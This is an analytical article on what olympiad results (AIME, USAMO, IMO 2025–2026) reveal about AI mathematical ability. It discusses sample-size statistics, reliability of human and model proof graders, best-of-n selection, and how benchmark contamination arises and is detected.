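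| USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 98% | average, probably of 4 | model jury, then people |
| IMO 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | 100% | one entry | IMO organisers, according to Xiaohongshu |
| IMO 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 4, all accepted | model jury; people marked one in four |
| IMO 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | best of several on each problem | language models |
| IMO 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71% | best of several on each problem | language models |

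### From the easy problems upward

Scores rose first on the easier problems. Epoch AI showed this in 2025 by sorting AIME, USAMO and IMO problems by difficulty on its ten-point scale, where olympiad problems are rated 7, 8 or 9. It used only problems from that year to reduce the risk that models had trained on them.

Several models already scored above 95% from level 2 to level 5, which covers all but the last two questions of an AIME paper. At levels 6 and 7, some model had solved every problem at least once, but the models did not succeed every time. GPT-5 scored more than 67% at both levels. Level 6 contained only four AIME questions, so Epoch AI also looked at the harder half of HMMT, a student-run tournament. GPT-5 scored 78% on those 15 problems and solved all but one at least once.

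Unreleased systems from Google and OpenAI each solved all three level-7 problems and both level-8 problems of IMO 2025 in a single attempt. xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy had solved the two USAMO 2025 problems that Epoch AI placed at level 8. Epoch AI concluded that level 8 might be nearly saturated, although it based this on very few problems.

No model in the analysis had solved a level-9 problem. Each of the 2025 papers had one, and Epoch AI added a third, Problem 6 of IMO 2024, which the public version of Deep Think failed to solve in ten attempts. But AlphaProof, a specialised system that worked in Lean, had solved it in 2024.

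By the summer of 2026, models could probably solve level-9 problems too. On USAMO 2026, GPT-5.4 lost about eight points over what were probably four attempts at the paper. A complete failure on one problem loses seven points, so it can have failed completely at most once, even on the hardest problem. GPT-5.5 lost too few points to have failed completely on any problem. Claude Opus 5 then solved every problem of IMO 2026 in all four attempts. This evidence is indirect because it comes from scores on whole papers, not on problems with known ratings. But IMO 2024, USAMO 2025 and IMO 2025 each had at least one level-9 problem, and it would be surprising if neither of the 2026 papers did.

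Seven students solved every problem at IMO 2026, so the exam had no problem as hard as those Evan Chen rates 50, which perhaps fewer than five contestants solve. Full marks on it are therefore little evidence that a model can solve the hardest problems the IMO has ever set. The exam's ordinary hard problems were still a useful test for most open-weight models. GLM 5.2, for example, scored zero on Problems 2, 3 and 6.

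Companies still report olympiad results, but they now report results on harder tests too. Anthropic had tested earlier Claude models on the USAMO and moved up to the IMO for Claude Opus 5. In the system card for that model, it also reported scores on two sets of research-level questions, RiemannBench and ArXivMath. Cline called RiemannBench a much better test than the olympiad it had just used. Das went further and wrote that the frontier of AI had "officially moved well past IMO math".

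## What a six-problem paper can distinguish

A model cannot get full marks on a fresh paper because it trained on the problems, but luck, an easy paper, generous marking or many attempts can still contribute to the score.

### How much a perfect paper proves

The statistics are simplest if each problem counts as either solved or unsolved, and human marks come close to that. According to *Captain guidance USEMO*, a guide to writing olympiad marking schemes, most schemes give 5 to 7 points for an essentially solved problem and 0 to 2 for an unsolved one. Scores of 3 and 4 are rare. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* reports that at IMO 2024, about a third of the contestants got full marks on each of the two medium problems and most of the rest got very little.

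Suppose a model solves each problem independently with the same probability p, its solve rate. Its chance of a perfect paper is then p^6. The lowest solve rate compatible with a perfect paper at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is 0.05^(1/6), or about 0.61. A model that fails nearly two problems in five would therefore still get a perfect paper one time in twenty. A model with a solve rate of 0.3 would get one less than once in a thousand papers, so full marks rule out a weak model but don't show that a model almost never fails. To show with the same confidence that its solve rate is above 0.95, a model would have to solve 59 problems in a row, the equivalent of about ten perfect papers.

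Google and OpenAI both announced in 2025 that their models had solved five problems out of six. This result determines the solve rate even less precisely, since by the same test it is compatible with any rate from 0.42 to 0.99.

Comparing two strong models is harder still. A model with a true solve rate of 0.90 fails five times as often as one with a rate of 0.98, which would matter to anyone relying on its proofs. Yet the weaker model would get a perfect score on 53% of papers and the stronger one on 89%. If each takes one paper, they tie about half the time, the stronger model scores higher 43% of the time, and the weaker one scores higher 6% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model would need to attempt about 135 problems, or more than 22 years of IMO papers.

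The problem is not just that six is a small number. A problem that nearly every model solves says little about any of them, and item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for exams, makes it possible to calculate how little. *Beyond Benchmarks* uses this theory to combine MathArena's results across many tests. It takes the probability that a model solves a problem to be

P = σ(α(θ − d)),

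where θ is the model's capability, d is the problem's difficulty, α is how sharply the problem separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A small increase in θ raises P at a rate of αP(1 − P). The outcome of a single attempt varies at random with variance P(1 − P). The information that the attempt carries about θ is the square of the first quantity divided by the second, which comes to α²P(1 − P).

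P(1 − P) is 0.25 for a problem that a model solves half the time, and 0.0196 for one it solves 98% of the time. Six problems that a model solves 98% of the time therefore carry less information together than one it solves half the time. The formula is symmetrical, so a problem that the model solves only 2% of the time is equally uninformative. A perfect paper also gives no upper limit on θ, since a higher capability always makes a perfect result more likely. MathArena avoids this by fitting the curve to many tests at once, including some that the best models still fail.

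### Four attempts at the same six problems

Testers often run each model four times, which gives them 24 solutions to mark. If these were independent, getting all 24 right would put the solve rate above 0.05^(1/24), or 0.88, instead of 0.61. But attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. A model that lacks the key idea on its first attempt will probably lack it on the other three, and Petrov and colleagues saw models repeat the same wrong approach in all four attempts.

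Suppose two models each solve 90% of olympiad problems on average, and each attempts all six problems on a paper four times. The first fails at random on one attempt in ten, whatever the problem, so it gets all 24 solutions right only 8% of the time. The second always solves nine tenths of olympiad problems and never solves the rest, so it gets all 24 right whenever the paper contains only problems it can solve, which happens 53% of the time. The second model's three extra attempts at each problem add no information.

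Most real models fall in between. If ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same problem, 24 solutions are worth about 24/(1 + 3ρ) independent ones, which is fewer than ten when ρ = 0.5. Claude Opus 5's 24 accepted solutions to IMO 2026 are therefore good evidence that it would solve those six problems again, but much weaker evidence about how it would do on IMO 2027, which could include a kind of problem it always fails.

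MathArena calculates its margins of error as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed score and n is the number of solutions, with every attempt counted separately. In its simulations, this formula was better calibrated than more complicated ones. On USAMO 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47%. With four attempts at each of the six problems, n is 24, the margins are about 17 and 20 percentage points, and the 27-point gap only just reaches statistical significance. If the four attempts at each problem always agreed, n would effectively be 6 and both margins would double. The gap would then be well within the noise, although some of that noise cancels because both models took the same paper. The formula also wrongly gives a perfect score a margin of zero. MathArena warns that its proof contests are too small to compare models reliably and uses them only to track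 the whole field's progress.

### The missing middle of IMO 2025

A paper can also be uninformative because the difficulty of its problems is badly spread. Greg Burnham made this case in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), published a few weeks after the two gold-medal announcements. Evan Chen rated the 2025 problems, in order, at 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50 on his MOHS difficulty scale. In Chen's ratings, which go back to 2000, only one other IMO had at least five problems at 25 or below, and only two other problems had reached 50.

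Burnham argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. Google had announced in May that Gemini Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public model, solved the IMO problem rated 25 in MathArena's test and earned substantial partial credit on the two rated 15. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 a year earlier. The sixth problem was so hard that failing it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. The paper had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so the new systems' limit could have been anywhere in that range.

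He also read the proofs to see whether they contained anything new. Problem 1 is about a triangular array of points with n points along each side. Together, n lines must cover every point, and the problem asks how many of them can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. The key is that for n ≥ 4, one of the lines must run along a side, because the triangle has 3n − 3 edge points and n lines that each cover at most two of them would be too few. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle with the same number of sunny lines, so it is enough to check n = 3. Chen's solution makes this reduction in one sentence, but both companies' models needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham suspected that the models could not picture the smaller triangle and relied on longer calculation instead.

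Problem 3 was the hardest one the models solved, and Burnham thought "just do what's obvious" was enough to solve it. It concerns functions that satisfy a divisibility condition for every pair of positive integers, and the key step is to substitute prime numbers into the condition. Chen, one of the coordinators who mark the IMO, had the same impression. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, blogging as vEnhance (2025), he describes waking at five in the morning, trying Problem 3 and having a full solution on paper by six. He normally counts himself lucky to solve a problem in that position within four and a half hours. The students also found the first five problems manageable, and 45 students tied on 35 points.

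Problem 6 asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. An obvious arrangement uses 4,048 tiles, but the minimum is 2,112. No language model found that number, let alone proved it was the minimum.

Burnham's one concession was that the results showed a real advance in reliability. Each company's system had a single submission and solved five problems without a logical gap, in a field where no program can check the answer automatically. This is a fair point, but it has the same statistical weakness as the rest of the evidence, because five successes in five attempts are compatible with a solve rate of 0.55 on problems of this difficulty. The second company's result does not double the sample, since both systems worked on the same five problems.

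The 2026 paper had a better spread. The table shows the median contestant's marks and the results of the eight models Cline tested, counting each model's best attempt at each problem.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median contestant's points | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Models with full marks, out of 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

Problem 1 did not separate any of the models, and Problems 4 and 5 separated only the weakest from the rest. The other differences all came from Problems 2, 3 and 6, which were hard enough to spread out the open-weight models but did not spread out the leaders. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 finished one point apart, and that point came from a single proof.

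These results support Burnham's emphasis on reliability, since the best models now solve whole papers repeatedly. He thought the 2025 paper had left open whether models could solve problems well beyond the easy-to-medium range. They can, including some on which the median contestant scores nothing. This does not make his essay wrong about the 2025 results, which could not have distinguished a system stuck at 25 from one about to solve problems rated 40. The 2026 paper, by contrast, had no problem hard enough to show where the leading models' limit was.

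### How people mark proofs

At the IMO, team leaders and coordinators negotiate each mark. The coordinators for each problem solve it and write a marking scheme before seeing any student's work. Coordinators and leaders then read the papers separately and meet to agree on each score. The leaders argue for their students, and the coordinators try to keep the marks consistent.

Some papers still contain mistakes that the marking scheme doesn't cover. vEnhance recalls that the coordinators for Problem 3 in 2025 spent a long time debating a deduction that they probably never had to make, while the scheme had no rule for other mistakes that students made, such as an example that worked except for the value of the function at 2. The scheme was also so strict that several times he had to call over the head of his marking team to confirm it to a leader.

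This matters for the 2025 gold medals because both companies scored exactly 35, the lowest score that earned gold, so losing one point on any of the five solutions would have meant silver. Google DeepMind said that IMO coordinators had graded its solutions by the same criteria as the students'. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) disputes claims of official grading, calling them "misrepresentations at best", and argues that asking a few coordinators for their opinion is very different from going through the channels that all the officials endorse. OpenAI used its own three markers, who all had to accept a proof before it counted, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. Requiring unanimity guards against one lenient marker, but IMO marking schemes are supposed to stay internal, and outside markers without the scheme could not know which small omissions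 would have cost a student a point. Burnham also found no gaps in the proofs, so the dispute casts doubt on the exact score but little doubt on the mathematics.

Trained markers disagree fairly often even when they share a marking scheme. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built a dataset called ProofBench from 435 model-written proofs of 145 contest problems. Five experts with experience of the Putnam or national olympiads marked the proofs out of 7, after a round of practice to align their standards. For the 41% of proofs marked by more than one expert, the marks differed by at least two points in 12.5% of cases. At that rate, two experts marking a six-problem paper would have a 55% chance of differing by two points or more on at least one problem. The rate is probably lower for very strong models, because markers have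 less to disagree about in a complete proof than in a flawed one.

When a model scores near full marks, most of its recorded failures may be marking errors. A two-mark error on a score of 21 out of 42 changes the number of lost marks by about a tenth, but on a score of 40 it either doubles the lost marks or eliminates them. The same problem arises when proofs are marked simply right or wrong. Suppose a marker wrongly rejects one correct proof in twenty and makes no other mistakes. These errors account for about 5% of the recorded failures for a model that solves half its problems, and about 70% for a model that solves 98%.

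Lenient marking makes the strongest models harder to tell apart. A perfect proof cannot score more than 7, so leniency raises only the scores of imperfect proofs. If a marker gives 7 to a proof that deserved 6, this may remove the only difference between two models on the whole paper.

### Language models as markers

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so testers increasingly leave it to language models. To test how well this works, Ma and colleagues had six models mark the ProofBench proofs, with and without help. The table shows each model's average error and how often its mark was within one point of the experts' mark. A plus sign before the error means the model was more generous than the experts.

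| Grader | Average error, no help | Average error, with marking scheme | Within one point, no help | Within one point, with marking scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | −0.38 | 50% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | −0.18 | 47% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +0.15 | 37% | 70% |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.31 | 50% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +0.42 | 34% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.00 | 32% | 50% |

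Without help, every model graded too high, by between one and nearly three points per problem. Even o3's error would add more than five points to a six-problem paper. A marking scheme removed most of this bias, but the best graders were still at least two points off on a quarter of the proofs. Ma and colleagues got their best result by also giving the grader a reference solution and combining several runs, which reduced the typical error to 0.93 points per proof.

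Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested model graders in two ways and got very different results. For IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model-written proofs marked by human experts, they asked models to sort the proofs into four categories of roughly equal size, from correct to incorrect. The best grader, o3, was right 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Yet when a Gemini-based grader marked 14 models on two sets of 30 problems, the total scores it gave them had correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 with the experts' totals.

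The two results are compatible. The Gemini-based grader had reference solutions and marking guidelines, while the graders in the sorting task saw only the problem and the proof. Errors on single proofs also tend to cancel over 30 problems, but less so over six, where the random error in the average mark is about 2.2 times as large. A high correlation is easy to get when the models' scores are far apart, and on the harder set they ranged from 3% to 38%. Nor does a high correlation show that a grader is as strict as the experts, because one whose totals were all five points above theirs would still correlate perfectly with them.

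MathArena tried to deal with these weaknesses when it marked USAMO 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from several reference solutions. The team then substantially rewrote most of the drafts, some of which were too rigid to accept small variations on a valid approach. Gemini also put every proof into a standard format so that a model's style would not affect its marks. A jury of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked each proof. If their marks were close, the lowest one counted. Otherwise, each juror saw all three assessments and marked the proof again, and the lowest new mark counted. MathArena used the lowest mark because model graders tend to be too generous.

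Human graders then reviewed every solution. The next table, calculated from the percentages in *Beyond Benchmarks*, gives their final marks out of 168 and how many points higher or lower the marks from the jury and from each juror alone would have been.

| Model marked | People's marks | Jury | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 160 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
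| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 125 | −1 | +19 | +10 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | −1 | +32 | +20 | 0 |

General leniency explains most of the jurors' error in the table. Researchers have often worried that models favour their own work, and there is a hint of this in Gemini but none in Claude. Gemini overrated its own work by 19 points and Claude's by 32, while Claude overrated its own by 20. A lenient juror can give back more marks to a model that lost more, so the share of lost marks given back is a fairer measure. Gemini gave back 44% of its own lost marks and 36% of Claude's, while Claude gave back 22% of its own and 23% of Gemini's. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate juror, but it lost too few marks for the table to show much about whether it favours itself.

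The jury as a whole came within one point out of 168 of the human marks for each of these models. This probably overstates the jury's accuracy, because the human graders saw the jurors' explanations while marking. On the two geometry problems, where many models had written pages of algebra, the graders assumed that the jurors had between them found every error, and mainly checked that similar errors had lost similar marks. A proof of either problem would therefore have lost no marks for an error that all three jurors missed.

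Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview as the three judges that had to agree when grading Claude Opus 5. Two of them were Anthropic's own models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were also the two lenient jurors on USAMO 2026, and GPT-5.4, the most accurate juror there, was not on the Opus 5 panel. Requiring unanimity catches an error only if at least one judge detects it, and lenient judges may well miss the same errors.

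The human check makes up for much of this. Anthropic fixed in advance which solutions the experts would grade, so it could not pick the best. The six solutions to which they gave full marks make up a complete paper, so the score of 42 does not depend on the model judges. The claim that all 24 solutions were correct does. Finding six correct solutions in a random sample of six from the 24 would not, by itself, rule out eight wrong ones among the other 18 at 95% confidence. Eight errors are unlikely given that three judges accepted every solution, but they could easily have missed one or two.

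Cline's gold medals for open-weight models are more exposed to marking errors. No person marked the proofs, and nine of the 48 final marks were 3s or 4s, which human markers rarely give. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 7, 4, 3, 7, 7 and 2, a total of 30. If a human marker had judged Problems 2 and 3 unsolved and given each 2 points, the total would have been 27, two short of gold.

### Attempts, selection and computing power

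The mathematician Terence Tao argued after IMO 2025 that an AI system's measured capability can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance it gets and with how its results are reported, so it is a mistake to think of a task as simply within or beyond the ability of current AI. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* makes a similar point about best-of-n, comparing it to letting several students work on the paper separately and then submit only their best solution, which would probably raise human scores too.

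Counting only the best of several attempts can greatly raise a model's score on a six-problem paper. A model that solves each problem 60% of the time gets a perfect paper about 5% of the time. If it has three attempts at each problem and only the best counts, it solves each problem 94% of the time and gets a perfect paper 67% of the time. Cline, which scored its models this way, acknowledges that retries and small changes to the prompt can shift the scores, and that olympiad problems do not give a stable estimate of a model's ability.

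Without an outside marker to choose the best proof, the benefit of generating several depends on how well the system can recognise a good one. Ma and colleagues tested this by comparing ways of choosing from the same 16 proofs per problem. The chosen proofs averaged 2.48 points out of 7 with a simple grader that only judged proofs right or wrong, 4.14 with their best grader, and 4.62 with the experts' own marks. Over six problems, these averages would come to about 15, 25 and 28 points. In 2026, the first total would have missed bronze and the other two would have earned silver.

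Developers can also build checking and revision into the system. One published method has Gemini 2.5 Pro look for errors in its own proofs and try to repair them. When Luong and colleagues tested this, the model's score rose from 55% to 70% on their basic proof problems and from 18% to 25% on the advanced ones. According to a Google statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google's Deep Think explored several lines of solution in parallel on the IMO 2025 paper, and its instructions included general hints on how to approach IMO problems. MathArena gave the public models no such hints but let them choose among 32 proofs per problem. Burnham estimated that this took ten to a hundred times the computing power of a single attempt, and he inferred that extra computing power could take an existing model much of the way to gold. If so, part of the gap between the public and unreleased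 systems that summer came from how much computing power they used.

Testing every model under the same rules does not always make a comparison fair. When MathArena raised its limit on code runs for Project Euler from 20 per problem to 200, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%, while models that had used fewer runs gained much less. The words "think step by step" in MathArena's prompt made Gemini 3 Flash stop reasoning too early. Claude Opus 4.6 kept running out of tokens on one set of hard problems until the team switched on a setting that the software warned against. MathArena has fixed all of these faults, but some had already affected published scores. A tester who runs a model once on a new olympiad paper may never notice a similar fault.

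Selective announcements can mislead in the same way as best-of-n. Suppose five companies each have a model with a solve rate of 0.8 and try the same paper privately. Each has a 26% chance of full marks, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%. If only successful companies publish, the public will usually hear of a perfect score and never learn about the other attempts. *IMO 2025* proposes that someone outside the AI companies should set and publish the conditions for such tests.

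## How published problems reach models and how this is detected

Once an olympiad paper is public, any model trained later may have learned from it, and the IMO is so famous that there are many copies to train on.

### From the exam room to the training data

Problem 1 of IMO 2019 is a typical case. Contestants in Bath, England, first saw it on 16 July 2019. It asks for all functions f from the integers to the integers that satisfy

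f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b))

for all integers a and b. Setting a = 0 and b = n + 1 makes the right-hand side f(f(n + 1)), and so does setting a = 1 and b = n. The two left-hand sides must therefore be equal, so f(0) + 2f(n + 1) = f(2) + 2f(n). This means that f changes by the same amount at every step and has the form mx + c. Putting that back into the equation leaves only f(x) = 0 for all x, or f(x) = 2x + c for any fixed integer c.

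The IMO's website offers past papers in many languages, because team leaders translate the problems for their contestants. Students post solutions on the AoPS forum soon after each contest, and Evan Chen publishes solution notes for every IMO and USAMO. The organisers' own solutions appear later, in a shortlist booklet that the IMO releases only after the following year's contest. The 2019 booklet, for example, came out in 2020. *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning* (2025), which explains this delay, treats the 2023 shortlist as safe for testing models trained before July 2024, but rules out the IMO papers of 2020 to 2023 as contaminated.

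Lean users have also written a formal version of the problem, which contains the answer because the theorem they prove is that f satisfies the equation exactly when it is one of the functions above. Test collections such as OlympiadBench add more copies by keeping problems and answers in public files that a developer can download along with the rest of the web.

Other collections exist specifically for training. NuminaMath has 859,000 question-and-answer pairs, according to Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*. About 190,000 of these are new olympiad-level pairs, and the rest come from existing sets such as MATH and GSM8K. (This is Sadegh Mahdavi. Hamed Mahdavi led the tests on shortlist problems in *Brains vs. Bytes*.)

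Mahdavi, Li and colleagues built the AoPS-Instruct dataset from the AoPS forum. They downloaded 1,076,712 threads and used a small language model to discard those without a mathematical question, which left 478,337. A larger model then extracted each question and the replies that answered it. Forum solutions are often terse, and training a model directly on them made it worse at standard tests, so a third model rewrote every solution in detailed steps, in one case expanding three sentences into eight numbered steps. The team then removed questions that shared ten words in a row with common test sets. This left 652,000 question-solution pairs, and the 647,255 from before 2024 became the training set. A popular problem can appear several times in the training set, with solutions that no longer match the wording on the forum.

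With web search, a model can also look up any of these copies during the test. *Diverse Inference* prevents this by testing without internet access. It also starts a new session for each problem, so no solution carries over from an earlier chat.

### Four ways exposure can raise a score

The most direct effect is verbatim memorization. A model that has learned a full solution to IMO 2019 Problem 1 can reproduce it and earn 7 points without solving the problem. A model can also lose marks by recalling the wrong solution when a new problem resembles an old one.

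Sometimes a model has memorized only the answer. Stating that the functions are 0 and 2x + c earns full credit on a final-answer version of the problem but little at the IMO, which requires a proof. A memorized answer still helps with the proof, because the model doesn't have to work out what to prove. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, DeepSeek's model often gave a correct final answer without a correct proof. Memorized answers could explain this, but so could guessing from small cases.

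Near copies are harder to judge. If each 2 in the equation is replaced by 3, the same two substitutions show that f is 0 or 3x + c. A model trained on this version has been trained on the whole method for solving the IMO problem, though not on the problem itself. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied the effect with Olmo 3, whose training data is public. They searched its post-training data for items that matched test questions in content but not in wording, then trained models on such duplicates. The models improved on other questions from the same test, but not on related tests. Training on questions that were similar only in topic did not produce this gain. At realistic rates of contamination, reworded duplicates could raise scores on the test's unseen questions about as much as exact copies, or more.

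Contamination is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. Students also practise on old problems, and nobody objects when a familiar trick helps them. But if practice improves a model's score on one test and not on a related one, the higher score is a poor measure of general mathematical ability.

Developers can also fit a system to a test without training on its problems, by running the test after every change and keeping the changes that raise the score. While developing Gemini Deep Think, Luong and colleagues had human experts grade 170 internal systems on their 30 advanced proof problems. If all 170 had a solve rate of 50% and their results were independent, the best would score about 75% by luck. Real systems differ in ability and tend to fail on the same problems, so the true effect was probably much smaller. Still, the published score of 65.7% on those problems is not an independent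 measurement of the finished model.

Removing copies of test problems from the training data does not prevent researchers from tuning their methods to the test. In *AgentMath*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to run code while solving problems. They removed training problems that resembled AIME 2024, AIME 2025 or HMMT 2025, and reported scores of 90.6%, 86.4% and 73.8% on those contests. This filtering does not show how much results on the same contests influenced their choice of methods.

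In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) cite a case in which companies privately tested up to 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before making one public. They propose that developers commit to a frozen model before the problems are revealed, which would rule out both tuning to the problems and choosing the version that happened to score best.

### Searching the training data

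The standard way to look for test problems in training data is n-gram matching, which flags a text if it shares a run of n words with a problem. AoPS-Instruct used runs of ten words, while AgentMath used runs of four, combined with other measures of similarity.

Matching runs of words can flag unrelated problems or miss copies, as IMO 2019 Problem 1 shows. Its phrase "for all integers a and b" appears in many unrelated problems, so short runs cause false alarms. If someone renames the variables to x and y and rewrites the first sentence, the problem is the same but shares hardly any runs of words with the original, and a translation shares none.

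*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report by the chip company NVIDIA on two new models, compares three ways to detect disguised copies of test tasks. NVIDIA made 4,361 copies of tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, disguising them in 13 ways that ranged from changing capital letters to translating the text. Matching runs of words found 26.3% of the copies. Comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, found 61.2%. A language model that read each pair of tasks and judged whether one gave away the other found 87.5%. None of the three methods wrongly flagged any of 731 tasks that were not copies.

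NVIDIA then used the methods together on its real training data and found matches for a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a sample of the MATH dataset. Several matches were Chinese translations, some of which asked for a number derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The translations shared almost no runs of words with the originals, but a model trained on them would still have learned the answers. NVIDIA removed them before training.

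Even this search can miss copies. The judging model checks only pairs already picked out by methods that use less compute, and it compares only problem statements, so it would miss a list of answers without the questions. NVIDIA's list of tests to protect also left out the AIME, the USAMO and the IMO, so the search does not show how many olympiad problems were in the data.

Outsiders usually cannot search a company's training data, and their substitutes give very different results. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A web search for matching text flagged 13.8% of them. A second test, which hid a word or a wrong answer option and asked six models to restore it, flagged 72.5% on average. Neither figure is a good estimate of contamination. A page on the web may never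 have entered the training data, and the search looked at only the top five results. The second test compares the models' success with the chance of picking the right word at random from the whole vocabulary, even though a hidden word can often be guessed from the rest of the question.

### Asking a model to finish the problem

Hiding a longer stretch of text makes a better memory test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of a problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest word for word. The table shows how often Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B succeeded.

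| Problems | Qwen, given 60% | Qwen, given 80% | Llama, given 60% | Llama, given 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 65.8% | 3.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 56.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 10.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math came out in September 2024, after that year's AIME and before the 2025 contest. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it completed six of the 30 problems from 2024 exactly and none from 2025. This is hard to explain without memorization, since the exact wording of the remaining 40% can't be deduced. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of each, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

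The figures for 80% are less reliable. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, so it cannot have trained on AIME 2025, yet it completed three of that year's problems. AIME questions often end with a stock phrase that asks for m + n, where m/n is a fraction in lowest terms, so a model can predict a short ending. The test can also miss contamination, because a model that trained on a translation or a rewritten solution may be able to solve the problem without being able to recite the original.

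Contamination had also misled research on how to train models. Other researchers had reported that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when trained with random rewards. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with long, newly generated arithmetic problems and found that only correct rewards brought steady gains. They concluded that random rewards had merely helped Qwen recall memorized answers. This comparison alone would not settle the matter, because the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 problems in more than their age, but the completion test also supports the conclusion.

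### Comparing old problems with new ones

If a model does much better on problems from before its training cut-off than on later ones, it may have remembered some of the older ones. Mahdavi, Li and colleagues used dated AoPS posts to look for such a drop. The accuracy of the models they tested fell by 2.4% to 23.6% over 18 months of posts.

They take this as a sign of possible contamination, but the problems in newer posts may have been harder. A sudden drop at each model's own cut-off would be stronger evidence than a gradual decline. The date of a post also shows only when someone posted the problem, which may be decades old. Treating such problems as new hides some of the contamination.

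Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 30 AIME questions of 2024 with their scores on the 30 questions of 2025. To allow for differences in difficulty, they used students' results to work out which scores corresponded to the same percentile in each year. If a model matched the top 10% of students in 2025, for example, it should also have matched the top 10% in 2024. A model that ranked much higher on the 2024 questions had probably trained on them.

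Most models scored 10% to 20% above the expected level on AIME 2024. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview exceeded it by nearly 60%, which Balunovic and colleagues called extreme contamination. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, probably because fewer training sets include that tournament. The researchers concluded that AIME 2024 was no longer suitable for testing models.

The method assumes that models and students find the same exam papers hard. If the 2024 questions suited models better than people, most models would score above the expected level without having trained on them. Comparing many models does not rule this out, because they all took the same two papers. QwQ's result is stronger evidence of training on the questions, because papers that suited models would have helped the others just as much. The completion test adds support because it does not depend on difficulty and found memorised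 AIME 2024 problems in another of Alibaba's models.

### Past USAMO and IMO problems

Direct measurements on the two olympiads are rarer. Luong and colleagues had experts grade models' proofs for the six USAMO 2025 problems, reworded versions of the six IMO 2024 problems, and 18 new problems written by IMO medallists. The table shows some of the scores.

| System | USAMO 2025 | IMO 2024, reworded | New problems |
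|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Heavy | 76.2% | 7.1% | 11.1% |
| o3 | 52.4% | 4.8% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 52.4% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| Grok 4 | 23.8% | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5 | 19.0% | 33.3% | 15.9% |
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO version | 69.0% | 76.2% | 61.1% |

Luong and colleagues suggest that some systems were overfitted to the USAMO paper. The case is strongest for Grok 4 Heavy. It failed to respond to three of the new problems, but full marks on all three would have raised its score on the new set to only 28%. GPT-5 and the ordinary Grok 4 did almost as well on the new problems as on the USAMO, so the new problems cannot have been much harder for every system. xAI had advertised Grok 4 Heavy's USAMO results, so the company had certainly tested the system on that exam and may have tuned it to the exam. Memorised solutions are another possible explanation.

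The evidence of contamination is weaker for o3. Its 52.4% (22 of 42 points) comes from one proof per problem. Its average over Petrov and colleagues' four attempts at the same exam was 22%, not far above its 15.1% on the new problems. Two lucky solutions would account for most of the difference between the two USAMO results. OpenAI also released o3 only about four weeks after the exam, which left little time to train on it.

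Google's researchers had used these same problems to tune the system with the small gap. Its score of 61.1% on the new problems therefore shows that it had not specialised in the USAMO paper, but does not show how it would do on problems its developers had never used.

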